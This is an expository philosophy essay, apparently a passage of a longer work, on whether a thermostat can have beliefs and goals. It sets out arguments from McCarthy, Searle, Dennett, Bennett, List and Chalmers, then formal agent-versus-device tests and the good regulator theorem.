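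Searle's list ends with "any kind of beliefs", which suggests that he means it as a range of examples, not a set of requirements. As requirements, it would be too strict, because he finds it natural to ascribe intentional states to dogs, and few dogs hold beliefs dogmatically. On this reading, he is claiming that the thermostat has no beliefs of any kind. McCarthy would then have to say what kind it does have, and Searle can fairly ask what remains of a belief with no strength, no feeling and no reasons behind it.

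Searle also mentions direction of fit, propositional content (what a belief claims) and conditions of satisfaction (how things must be for the belief to be true). McCarthy has a better answer to this part. He concedes some of the content by saying that we supply the sentence's structure, but "The room is too cold" can still be true or false of the room while the thermostat is in the state he pairs with it. This doesn't settle whether the pairing belongs to the thermostat or only to McCarthy's list.

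Searle's remaining argument is that if thermostats have beliefs, the mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind has no distinct subject to study. This doesn't follow, because things that share a property can still differ in important ways. Everything in a kitchen has a temperature, but an oven is still different from a freezer. McCarthy's criteria likewise allow things with beliefs to differ widely in reasoning, communication and beliefs about beliefs. He also doesn't find beliefs everywhere. He thinks it is hard to ascribe any to cars, though they are more complicated than thermostats. Searle does have a point against anyone who says that belief in McCarthy's sense is what distinguishes the mental from everything else, because thermostats would then count as mental.

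Searle also argues that we naturally describe our tools with words that really apply to us because tools are extensions of our purposes. We say that a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. He thinks nothing philosophical follows from this way of talking.

Explaining why people say something doesn't show that it is false. People have understandable reasons for saying that their dogs are hungry, for example, and they are often right. But Searle's explanation accounts for a detail that McCarthy's criteria don't settle. The sentences about the strip and the sensor fit the thermostat's behaviour as well as the sentences about the room, yet McCarthy, like nearly everyone, took its beliefs to be about the room. We would expect this if the content of those beliefs came from the people who want to be warm.

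### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy complained that Searle had misunderstood him. He said he had never meant his test of usefulness to cover light switches, and that the beliefs also have to satisfy axioms like those in his earlier paper.

McCarthy's criteria don't by themselves rule out light switches, though. We could say that a switch has the goal of keeping the light as people want it, and that it acquires one of two beliefs, "They want it on" or "They want it off", when someone presses it. This description is short and consistent, and it makes everything the switch does rational. The reason not to use it is that we already have a better way to express what we know, which is to say that the switch is up or down.

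A heating engineer can describe a thermostat better without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy says only that it is sometimes suitable to ascribe beliefs to one, and his example is telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it. The child knows about being fooled and may know nothing about metal strips. So whether it is useful to ascribe a belief to a thermostat depends partly on who is speaking and to whom. That is a sensible rule for using the word "belief", but Searle was making a claim about the thermostat itself, which is the same whoever describes it.

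McCarthy then compares beliefs in thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only dealt with empty sets and single objects, but a number system should still include 0 and 1. Without 0, 5 − 5 would have no answer. He thinks a formal theory of belief likewise has to cover the simple cases as well as the interesting ones.

This is a good reason for the theory to cover thermostats, but not for concluding that they have beliefs. Counting 0 as a number doesn't mean that there is anybody in an empty room. Searle says that a computer's understanding is zero, not partial or incomplete. Someone could accept McCarthy's theory of belief for people and robots, include the thermostat as its simplest case, and agree with Searle that it has no beliefs, whereas McCarthy thinks it has one at any given time. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't show which of them is right.

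### Is the dispute only about a word?

McCarthy and Searle seem to agree about how thermostats work, so perhaps they disagree only about what to call a belief. We can check this by replacing the word with two terms. Let a *thin* belief be a state that belongs on a good list by McCarthy's criteria, and let a *full* belief be a state of the kind people have, which can be, for example, strong or weak, rational or superstitious. Searle could accept that thermostats have thin beliefs, as long as nobody took this to mean that they literally believe anything. McCarthy doesn't claim that they have full beliefs, since he says that they don't reason or have beliefs about their beliefs. Measuring a thermostat therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

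Searle takes McCarthy to mean that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children. McCarthy partly invited this reading when he said that an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to turn up the heating. We can also expect her to think again if a thermometer shows 24 °C, and to be able to say what is wrong with the room. If a thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold, we can expect only that it will turn up the heating. So by McCarthy's own standard, the word expresses only a small part of what it expresses about Anna.

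What a thin belief leaves out can mislead people. If a night guard believes that there is a fire, we expect him to look for smoke and to be puzzled if he finds none. A smoke detector with a thin belief that there is a fire does neither. We can define "belief" as narrowly as we like, but people tend to keep the expectations that go with the ordinary word. We would have to examine the machine itself to find out how many of those expectations it meets.

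Even if we used separate words for thin and full beliefs, McCarthy and Searle would disagree about whether a full belief is a thin belief with more added. McCarthy thinks people can develop theories of belief for machines, where the setting is simpler, and later apply them to humans. In his 1986 notes, he describes ordinary mental notions as ascriptions of structure that we infer from behaviour. Children learn to ascribe beliefs and desires to other people without knowing anything about neurons. McCarthy admits that this approach leaves some things out, such as the effects of cocaine, and calls the usefulness of such abstract theories a bet. Searle thinks beliefs come from the causal powers of brains, or of something with equivalent powers. In his view, a machine that lacks those powers doesn't get closer to having a belief by acquiring more structure.

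They also disagree about whether having a belief is a fact about the system itself. Searle insists it must be, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. McCarthy thinks some mental concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory. His analogy is two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees. They can settle it by watching a film because they accept the same theory of skiing, even though neither could fully describe a world in which the pupil did bend them.

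This gives McCarthy a reasonable answer about hurricanes, because a theory can fail to fit. In his letter to Dennett, he says that objects that arose neither by design nor by natural selection almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. But a description can fit a thing without showing that the thing has beliefs. If Maria is alone on an island and believes that the tide is coming in, she believes it whether or not anyone would find it useful to say so. McCarthy can say that the thermostat's strip is bent, and that his list fits it, whether or not anyone is watching. Searle would agree that the strip is bent but deny that being bent amounts to believing anything, even if the list fits.

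## Does successful prediction make the attribution true?

Searle can accept that McCarthy's list of beliefs fits the thermostat and still deny that the thermostat believes anything. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thinks that if treating something as a believer lets us predict it reliably and in many different respects, then it is a believer, and there is no further fact about belief for Searle to appeal to.

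### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could take the *physical stance* and calculate the move from the laws of physics and the present state of every component. This would work in principle but take far too much work in practice. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. If she has the program, she could take the *design stance* and follow the instructions herself, assuming that each part does its job. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is to take the *intentional stance* and ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information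 the machine has.

Each of these shortcuts saves work and adds a risk. Predictions from the design stance fail if the machine breaks down. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail if the machine works as designed but a poor design makes the program overlook the best move.

All three stances are easy to take toward a thermostat. A physicist can calculate how far the metal strip bends at 18.9 °C and whether it touches the contact. An engineer can use the rule that the heat comes on below 19 °C and goes off above 21 °C. Anyone else can say that the thermostat wants the room at about 20 °C, believes it is too cold, and will therefore turn on the heating.

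In 1971, Dennett wrote that the predictions about the chess computer come out the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs or "belief-analogues". He did not claim that it really had beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes a much stronger claim, defining a true believer as any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. On this view, really believing something takes no more than having that belief on the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour.

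A thermostat is reliably predictable, but it is harder to call it "voluminously" predictable. It only turns the heating on or off, so there is little to predict.

### The lectern, the engineer and the Martians

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on a wide range of things. Dennett's list includes clams, which won't open until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and apple trees, some of which are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes falls for a second-best path. Dennett doesn't try to separate the real believers on this list from things we merely treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting would never end. But his definition of belief is uninformative unless it excludes something.

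Dennett's test case is the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett argues that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The intentional stance gave us no new prediction.

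Attributing a desire to a thermostat is more useful for prediction. Suppose Maria has never heard of metal strips but thinks the box on the wall wants the room at about 20 °C. She can predict that the heating will come on if she leaves a window open in January and stay off in a heatwave. The thermostat also differs from the lectern in a way that doesn't depend on what anyone knew beforehand. If porters carry the lectern down to the cellar, it stays there. To keep our predictions right, we would have to attribute a new belief about where the centre of the world is to the lectern every time somebody moved it, whereas we can attribute the same desire to the thermostat in all weathers.

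An engineer, though, gains nothing by ascribing that desire, because her rule about the two switching temperatures predicts more than Maria's does. As the room cools from 21 °C, a device that wanted it at 20 ought to call for heat at 19.5, but the thermostat doesn't. Maria could change the desire to "between 19 and 21", but then she couldn't predict, as the engineer can, whether the heat will be on at 19.5.

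Dennett concedes that for people who aren't mechanically minded, the intentional view of a simple thermostat is just a "handy and largely innocuous crutch". Even the best engineers find it hard to think about a space probe without describing it as trying or believing things, but perhaps this only shows that they have limits too. If we ascribe beliefs to a device only when we have no better way to understand it, the same device could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, which Dennett finds intolerable.

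The philosopher Robert Nozick put the most extreme form of this worry to Daniel Dennett. He imagined Martians who understand us as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They could predict the closing figures on the stock exchange by following the particles, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. From their point of view, would we have no beliefs?

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. But he could have dialled with his other hand, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see that all these different movements place the same order, they have missed something about the world.

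Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and the human, who is listening, gathers that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a vast number of physical interactions to reach it, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. If the Martian has no idea of belief or desire, the human's success will look like magic to him.

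Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs. He thinks the flaw is instructive, because beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves. The Martians must therefore have concepts like belief, even if they fail to apply them to us.

The argument is persuasive about people but much less so about thermostats. Martians who calculated the path of every atom in every thermostat would also miss the pattern that metal strips and electronic sensors both turn on the heat when they get colder than 19 °C. This pattern is real, but we can describe it completely from the design stance. Dennett claims that some patterns in human behaviour are visible only from the intentional stance. For example, nobody has a switching rule that predicts from Mrs Gardner's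 half of a telephone call that two people will arrive with a bottle of wine.

### Emptying the thermostat and filling it up again

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, "going along with the gag". It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that running the boiler is the way to warm the room.

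Dennett then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can ascribe to it only the belief that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The letters are blanks that we can fill in differently by attaching the same control mechanism to other equipment. He mentions a water tank and a train.

| Blank | In a room | In a water tank | On a train |
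|---|---|---|---|
| A | The room | The tank | The train |
| F | Warm | Full | Fast |
| G | Cold | Empty | Slow |
| K | Turn on the boiler | Open the inlet valve | Open the throttle |

An engineer could move the controller from the room to the train by changing only what its sensor and output wires were connected to. It would still switch at its two thresholds, and it could not detect that it was now regulating speed.

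Next, Dennett adds connections to the world. He gives the thermostat an eye that can recognize people huddled up and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It now also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing around the doors. As a result, the device can reach each belief-like state from several others and use it as a premise for several more.

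Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but heating a room. Detecting shivering doesn't help regulate a water tank, and the date and the city are no guide to a train's speed. If someone connected the enriched device to a train, its sensors would register the change and put it into a different state. Eventually, Dennett says, only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

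The same trick works on our own beliefs, but only in fantasy. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what its inhabitants call water has a different chemical composition. If you changed places with your double overnight, you would never know. Your substitute environment has to be a nearly perfect copy of the whole planet, whereas a thermostat's can be a water tank with the right sensor. Dennett concludes that we differ from thermostats in degree, with no "magic moment" in the progression from one to the other. He adds that the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works.

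Dennett's account counts against the claim that a feedback loop is sufficient for having an opinion, even though he is often read as defending the thermostat's beliefs. In his treatment, a bare loop supplies only the form of a belief, with blanks where the subject matter should be. The thermostat's state is about this boiler, he says, because it is attached to this boiler, and we could attach the same loop to another one tomorrow. Adding more loops would not give the state a richer meaning, since a controller with ten more, for ten more rooms, would just have ten more forms with blanks. The knowledge of geography and the ear that Dennett adds do enrich it, because they let the device reach the same conclusion in several ways.

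A feedback loop can be a poor candidate for the intentional stance. The light-chasing machine that Rosenblueth and his colleagues described is still a feedback loop when it overcorrects and misses, because it still measures the effect of its own action. But anyone who treats it as a rational agent trying to reach the light will predict its behavior badly, which makes it less of a believer by Dennett's definition.

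Dennett was still using the thermostat as an example in 2009, when, according to *Agents and Devices* (2018), he described it as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices*, which develops a mathematical version of the stance, treats the thermostat as a borderline case because the rule "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple a description as the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

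### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who considered himself Dennett's ally, thought the thermostat should fall outside that boundary. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should explain an animal's movements by its wants and thoughts when chemistry offers explanations that go deeper and apply more widely. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry. Another is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at the animal however we like. Bennett says that Dennett often sounds as if he means this, and that it is how thermostats enter the discussion and "makes some people's blood boil".

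Bennett's own answer is the "unity condition", which lets us explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may well get it fed, but the same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, so we have no reason to explain the movement by a desire for food.

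An animal may stalk, dig or climb, sometimes because of a smell and sometimes because of a sound or a flash of movement. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes, but in each one the animal has some way to get food and moves in a way that tends to get it. (Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble ones with food in them, because animals make mistakes.) We have to mention food to say what the episodes have in common, and doing so also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing how.

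The condition also helps us decide what an animal wants. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it might want the others to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might just want them to climb a tree. If it cries out in situations where the others respond to leopards in various ways, not only by climbing, that favours the first explanation.

The thermostat fails the test about as clearly as the tentacles do. Every time it turns on the heat, the strip has bent past the same point and the same switch has closed. "It wants the room warm" groups together no cases that "the switch closes at 19 °C" doesn't already cover. McCarthy's point about thermostats of different makes doesn't change this, because the rule about 19 °C covers all of them too.

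Adding more equipment doesn't automatically change this. Suppose a house has a controller that can run the heater, shut the windows, open the blinds to let in the sun, or text the caretaker. It has one temperature sensor, and whenever the reading drops below 19 °C, it does these things in turn until the reading rises. Its actions are varied, but the same stimulus still precedes each one. Bennett says that when a single kind of stimulus is always present, the behaviour doesn't support attributing wants and thoughts about the goal.

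Suppose the controller also has a camera that can spot frost on the glass, a microphone that picks up complaints, and a weather forecast. On a bright morning with a cold front coming, it opens the blinds before the temperature has dropped. At night it sees frost and runs the heater. When somebody mentions a draught, it shuts a window. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but they all help keep the house warm. If we disconnect the heater, we can reasonably predict that the controller will do something else about the cold. We have much better grounds for saying that this device wants the house warm, and the same is true of Dennett's enriched thermostat.

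An engineer might object that she wrote the controller's behaviour as thirty separate rules and can predict it from those. But suppose she didn't plan for a situation in which the heater has failed, the blinds have jammed and the caretaker isn't answering. A controller with only her thirty rules will do nothing. One that can work out the effects of its actions might switch on the oven, which fits the prediction "It will keep the house warm somehow" but can't be predicted from her list. The unity condition is a matter of degree, so it doesn't settle how many routes are enough. But as Bennett points out, something can still fail to meet such a condition to any degree.

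Bennett also disagrees with Dennett about where a machine's goals come from. Dennett, as Bennett reports him, holds that we can ascribe desires to a machine only because of what its owners want it for. Bennett thinks it depends on how the machine behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings. On Bennett's view, an ordinary thermostat has no claim to a goal of its own, but a controller that kept finding new ways to heat the house would have one, even though somebody bought it for that purpose.

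### Does belief depend on who is predicting?

Dennett's critics have long complained that he makes beliefs depend on the observer. He gave them good reason in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later, he admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading and tried to discourage it. He says we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is a perfectly objective matter. Similarly, a hiker can choose which map to use, but her choice doesn't affect whether the map shows the bridge in the right place.

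Maria, alone on her island, believes that the tide is coming in. Nobody is there to predict that she will move her shoes, but anyone who took the intentional stance would predict it correctly. On Dennett's account, that is enough for her to have the belief.

Dennett allows that two interpretations of the same behaviour may be equally good, and better than any others. In that case there is no fact about which beliefs the system has, although it is a fact that the two interpretations are tied. He expects this to make almost no practical difference with people, except when they are, for example, deceiving themselves. With a thermostat, ties are normal, because attributing beliefs about its metal strip predicts the switching as well as attributing beliefs about the room does. At most, he can attribute to the thermostat a belief whose content is partly unspecified.

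Bennett suggests that Dennett should drop the word "stance", because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is. If a thing's behaviour has to meet certain conditions, then it either meets them or doesn't, and our attitude to it makes no difference.

However, a system might not have beliefs even if attributing them to it is objectively successful at predicting its behaviour. We can predict a skilled puppeteer's puppet very well by supposing that it wants some sausages and believes that a crocodile is asleep, but the only plans and beliefs involved are the puppeteer's. Dennett could say that we are really predicting the puppeteer and the puppet together. That is sensible, but we know it because we can see the strings, not because our predictions about the puppet went wrong.

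The philosopher Christian List avoids this difficulty with a version of Dennett's view. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, whereas Dennett makes it the definition. List compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He says that physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, but don't think that gravity consists in being a good explanation. Since evidence can mislead, List can say that it does so in the puppet's case.

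A correct prediction supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses would have done worse. The engineer's rule predicts the thermostat's behavior at least as well as its supposed desire does, so successful prediction is not evidence for the desire. List argues similarly. He would see a system as an agent that makes choices, and so as a candidate for free will, only if doing so explained its behavior clearly better than the alternatives. He says an explanation of the thermostat without choices is perfectly feasible and by some standards simpler.

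List says the same about a chess computer, because we can describe it as a function from each position to the next one. This is less convincing because the thermostat's rule fits on one line, while nobody could write out the chess function position by position. The practical way to state the function is that the computer picks the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that this may bring choice back in.

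### Chalmers on quasi-beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) takes up the same problem for AI systems. He wants researchers to be able to log an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. He groups Dennett with a tradition that interprets minds from behaviour alone, and says this tradition has lost ground to approaches that also examine what is going on inside, where the puppet's strings would be found.

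Chalmers says that a thermostat, his example of a very simple system, may not have propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but that it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls these *generalized* propositional attitudes. The wider term is useful because people usually think beliefs require a mind, but readily talk about the goals of things that may not have one. He leaves the exact conditions for having such an attitude to later work. Without them, we can't tell from his remark whether the thermostat's goal comes from the feedback loop or from the person who set the dial.

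Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that chatbots are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As Congdon (2025) quotes him in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Philosophers like Dennett define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses this definition only for his new term, because he thinks most philosophers don't accept that being interpretable in this way is enough for real belief. He warns that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and need not involve any mental states. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape.

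By this standard, a thermostat quasi-believes that the room is too cold, and Searle could agree without changing his view. Congdon complains that the idea applies too easily to be much use. It fits ELIZA, a very basic early chatbot, just as well, since we could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. He thinks that at some point we have to find out whether a system has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Chalmers's definition doesn't tell us how to do that, and he doesn't claim that it does. It lets people agree on what a system will do while still disagreeing about whether it believes anything. Dennett made a similar point in 1971 when he said that we could call the chess computer's states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions.

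## Can a formal test decide whether a controller has beliefs and goals?

Dennett's definition depends on how well the intentional stance predicts a system, and Bennett's condition depends on how many different episodes a goal brings together. Both are matters of degree, and neither philosopher says how to measure them. Several researchers have since stated ideas like these mathematically, so that we can apply the definitions to a particular controller.

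### Mechanism or goal-seeker?

*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, compares two ways of explaining what a system has done. At each time step the system receives an input and returns an output. A *device* description gives the output directly as a function of what has happened so far. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it.

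The comparison covers many descriptions of each kind. Let D be the probability that devices give to the observed outputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration, with some devices weighted more heavily than others. Let A be the same average for agents with different goals. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

One way to choose the weights is to give a description of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose we compare only two descriptions, a switching rule and a goal, and both predict a thermostat's behaviour perfectly. If they are equally long, the odds are even. If the goal is 5 bits shorter, the odds that the thermostat is an agent are 2^5 = 32 to 1, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

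The 97% comes from the language used to write the descriptions, not from the thermostat's behaviour. Both descriptions predicted that behaviour equally well, so another year of watching would not change the figure. In a language with a short word for the switching rule, the rule might be 5 bits shorter than the goal, and the probability of an agent would be 3%.

*Agents and Devices* treats the thermostat as a borderline case because its rule and its goal are of similar length. A thrown stone is better described as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of the program AlphaGo, which picks moves in the board game Go without searching ahead, is better described as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, while a mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

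The borderline verdict on the thermostat assumes a single switching temperature. A thermostat with a gap between 19 and 21 °C is much harder to describe as an agent. Suppose we note once a minute whether the heat is on. Because of the gap, the goal of keeping the room as close as possible to 20 °C predicts this correctly only about half the time, while the switching rule predicts it correctly every time. Each minute therefore roughly doubles the odds that the thermostat is a device rather than an agent, and after an hour they are around 2^60 to 1.

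The agent description works better if the goal is instead to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C while switching as rarely as possible. The best way to do that is to heat until 21 and then wait until 19. This goal is slightly longer, but with it the description predicts every minute correctly, which puts the thermostat back near the borderline. The result therefore depends on whether the observer thought to include that goal.

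The experiments in *Agents and Devices* depend on the observer's choices in the same way. They take place on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time along a path that the experimenter chooses. A device can react only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, so a device needs a response for 24 situations, and there are 4^24, or roughly 10^14, ways to choose those responses. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. The likelihoods in the paper work out to these odds:

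| Path of the triangle | Odds |
|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The formula still classifies the triangle that wanders to the blue balloon as an agent, which the paper attributes to how hard that balloon is to reach. Neither a device description nor an agent description fits the random path well, but the formula has to divide all the probability between the two, so it favours a device by default.

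In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the test includes only agents that stick to a single goal, the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. If the agents can occasionally change goals, the same moves give odds of several hundred trillion to 1 that it is an agent. Orseau and his co-authors accept that the result depends on such assumptions. They call the probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

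A goal's length is also hard to compare neutrally with a mechanism's. We can turn any goal into a device description by attaching a general-purpose planning program, so if only length counts, the goal can be shorter than the mechanism by at most the length of that program. If we also count computing time for devices but not the planning time of agents, nearly everything may look like an agent. One remedy in the paper is to count the goal's length twice. Suppose a device's total is 20 bits, including its computing time, and the goal is 15 bits long. If the goal is counted once, the agent description is favored by 32 to 1. Counting it twice raises its total to 30 bits, which favors the device by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1.

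### As-if agency

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study *as-if agency*, or what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent. They don't try to sort systems into agents and devices, and they leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They acknowledge that writers disagree about whether thermostats are agents. They include thermostats in the theory because, even if the sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks something important, it is still worth explaining in what sense it behaves like an agent.

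Their theorist knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, which is more than an observer would know from watching it for a while. She imagines a *teleo-environment*, a world that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings and produces a success signal that the system can't see. She supposes that the system aims to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once. If no other behaviour would do better in that world, she may attribute to the system the belief that it lives there and the goal of succeeding. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one.

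A theorist might attribute to a thermostat the belief that the house loses heat overnight and the goal of keeping the temperature between 19 and 21 °C until dawn. The thermostat can't do better than to keep it there, so this belief and goal are permissible. Many others are too. If a system would succeed whatever it did, all behaviours are equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore find that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, although it may be trivial.

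A stricter test would require a world in which no other behaviour does as well as the system's own. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a world exists exactly when the system's behaviour is deterministic. If a random mixture of behaviours is best, each behaviour in the mixture would do just as well by itself, so the mixture fails the test. For a deterministic system, we can imagine a world in which a single departure from its actual behaviour permanently ruins its chances of success.

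We can find a belief and a goal that make our thermostat's behavior optimal, but we can do the same for a thermostat that is wired backwards. It believes that the only way to succeed is to heat hot rooms and let cold ones cool. Similarly, a timer that runs the heater for one hour in every two believes that following this schedule is the only way to succeed. McGregor and colleagues call the result a "no-go theorem" in a sense, and present it as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, because behaving optimally for some belief and goal can't distinguish agents from other systems if every system does it.

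A defender of that test can reply that these beliefs take far too long to state. A goal that lists every correct switching has to include the whole switching rule, so it will usually be longer than the rule and get less weight. This is fair, but the test then relies on the length penalty to separate agents from devices, and that penalty depends on the observer's language. McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say which of the permissible attributions are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources.

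They also study how attributed beliefs should change with experience, where an attributed belief can differ from what someone really believes. Suppose Priya is stranded with a radio that can send but not receive. She has sent a call for help, which had a 90% chance of getting through. If it did, a second call would too. If it didn't, the radio is broken and only her flare will bring help. She can do one more thing before dark. She should fire the flare, even though the radio probably works, because what she does now matters only if the first call failed.

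A theorist could attribute to Priya the belief that the radio is broken. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for an ideal agent, it is always permissible to update the attributed belief on everything the agent has sensed and done, while also assuming that it has not yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*. The theorist could equally well say that Priya thinks the radio probably works and cares only about the first call or flare that succeeds. Both attributions fit everything she does with the radio and the flare, but only the second is true of her. We could find that out by asking her, but we can't ask a thermostat.

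### Does a good regulator need a model?

Another argument is that nothing can control a system well without representing it. Conant and Ashby (1970) claim to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. If they are right, engineers who build a complex controller must model the system it controls, and the brain must model its surroundings because it regulates its owner's survival. A thermostat would also seem to need a model of the room.

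Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that can take various actions, and an outcome that depends on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. (By this measure, a room that is always at 5 °C is as well regulated as one that is always at 20.) Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state. In other words, its action is a function of the state of the system.

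The proof is short. Suppose half of all days are cold and the rest are mild, and a caretaker keeps a room comfortable by heating it only on cold days. If he forgets on one cold day in ten, the room is cold on 5% of all days, and the entropy rises from 0 to about 0.29 bits. In general, if a regulator varies between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by shifting towards the action with the more common outcome. So when the entropy is as low as possible, all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. The caretaker might have a gas fire and an electric one that warm the room equally well, and choose between them at random. This doesn't raise the entropy, but it is an unnecessary complication, so the simplest regulator always uses the same fire.

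This is much weaker than the slogan. Conant and Ashby say that a regulator that isn't a model can be just as good, though it will be needlessly complicated. A more serious problem is that they require very little of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copies its input to its output would count. So would a heater jammed on in a place so cold that heating is always the right action, because "always heat" is still a function of the weather. He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system.

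An ordinary thermostat isn't even a model in this weak sense. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a thermostat as its standard example, but that thermostat measures random changes in the outdoor temperature. An ordinary one has no outdoor sensor. When it is 0 °C outside, the heat is sometimes on and sometimes off, so the thermostat's action isn't a function of the outdoor temperature. It isn't a function of the room's temperature either, because the heat may be on or off at 20 °C.

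This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about the best possible regulators. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. A cow can respond both after an error and before one. Its brain generates more heat if its blood gets colder, but when icy air blows past, sensors in its skin prompt its body to respond before its blood has cooled. The thermostat regulates only by error, which makes it a feedback loop.

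People who design simple controllers may think it is a mistake to say that a thermostat contains a model. A model, in the usual sense, has parts that relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the real thing do. Some controllers contain one, such as a simulation of how the room will warm up over the next hour. But nothing in a simple thermostat's metal strip or switch corresponds to the fact that heaters warm rooms. The designer had to know that fact, but the device only has to be wired correctly. If someone connected it to an air conditioner instead, it would keep cooling a cold room, and no part of it would detect the mistake.

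The strip carries information about the room, since anyone who knows how far it is bent can work out the temperature, and someone could reasonably call it a very simple model with one variable. However, a thermometer carries the same information and doesn't control anything. A thermostat controls the temperature through its rule for switching the heat on and off, and that rule doesn't model anything in the room. The designer chose the wiring because heaters warm rooms, so we could say the wiring embodies that fact. But a raincoat embodies the fact that rain is wet in the same way, and few people would call it a model of the weather.

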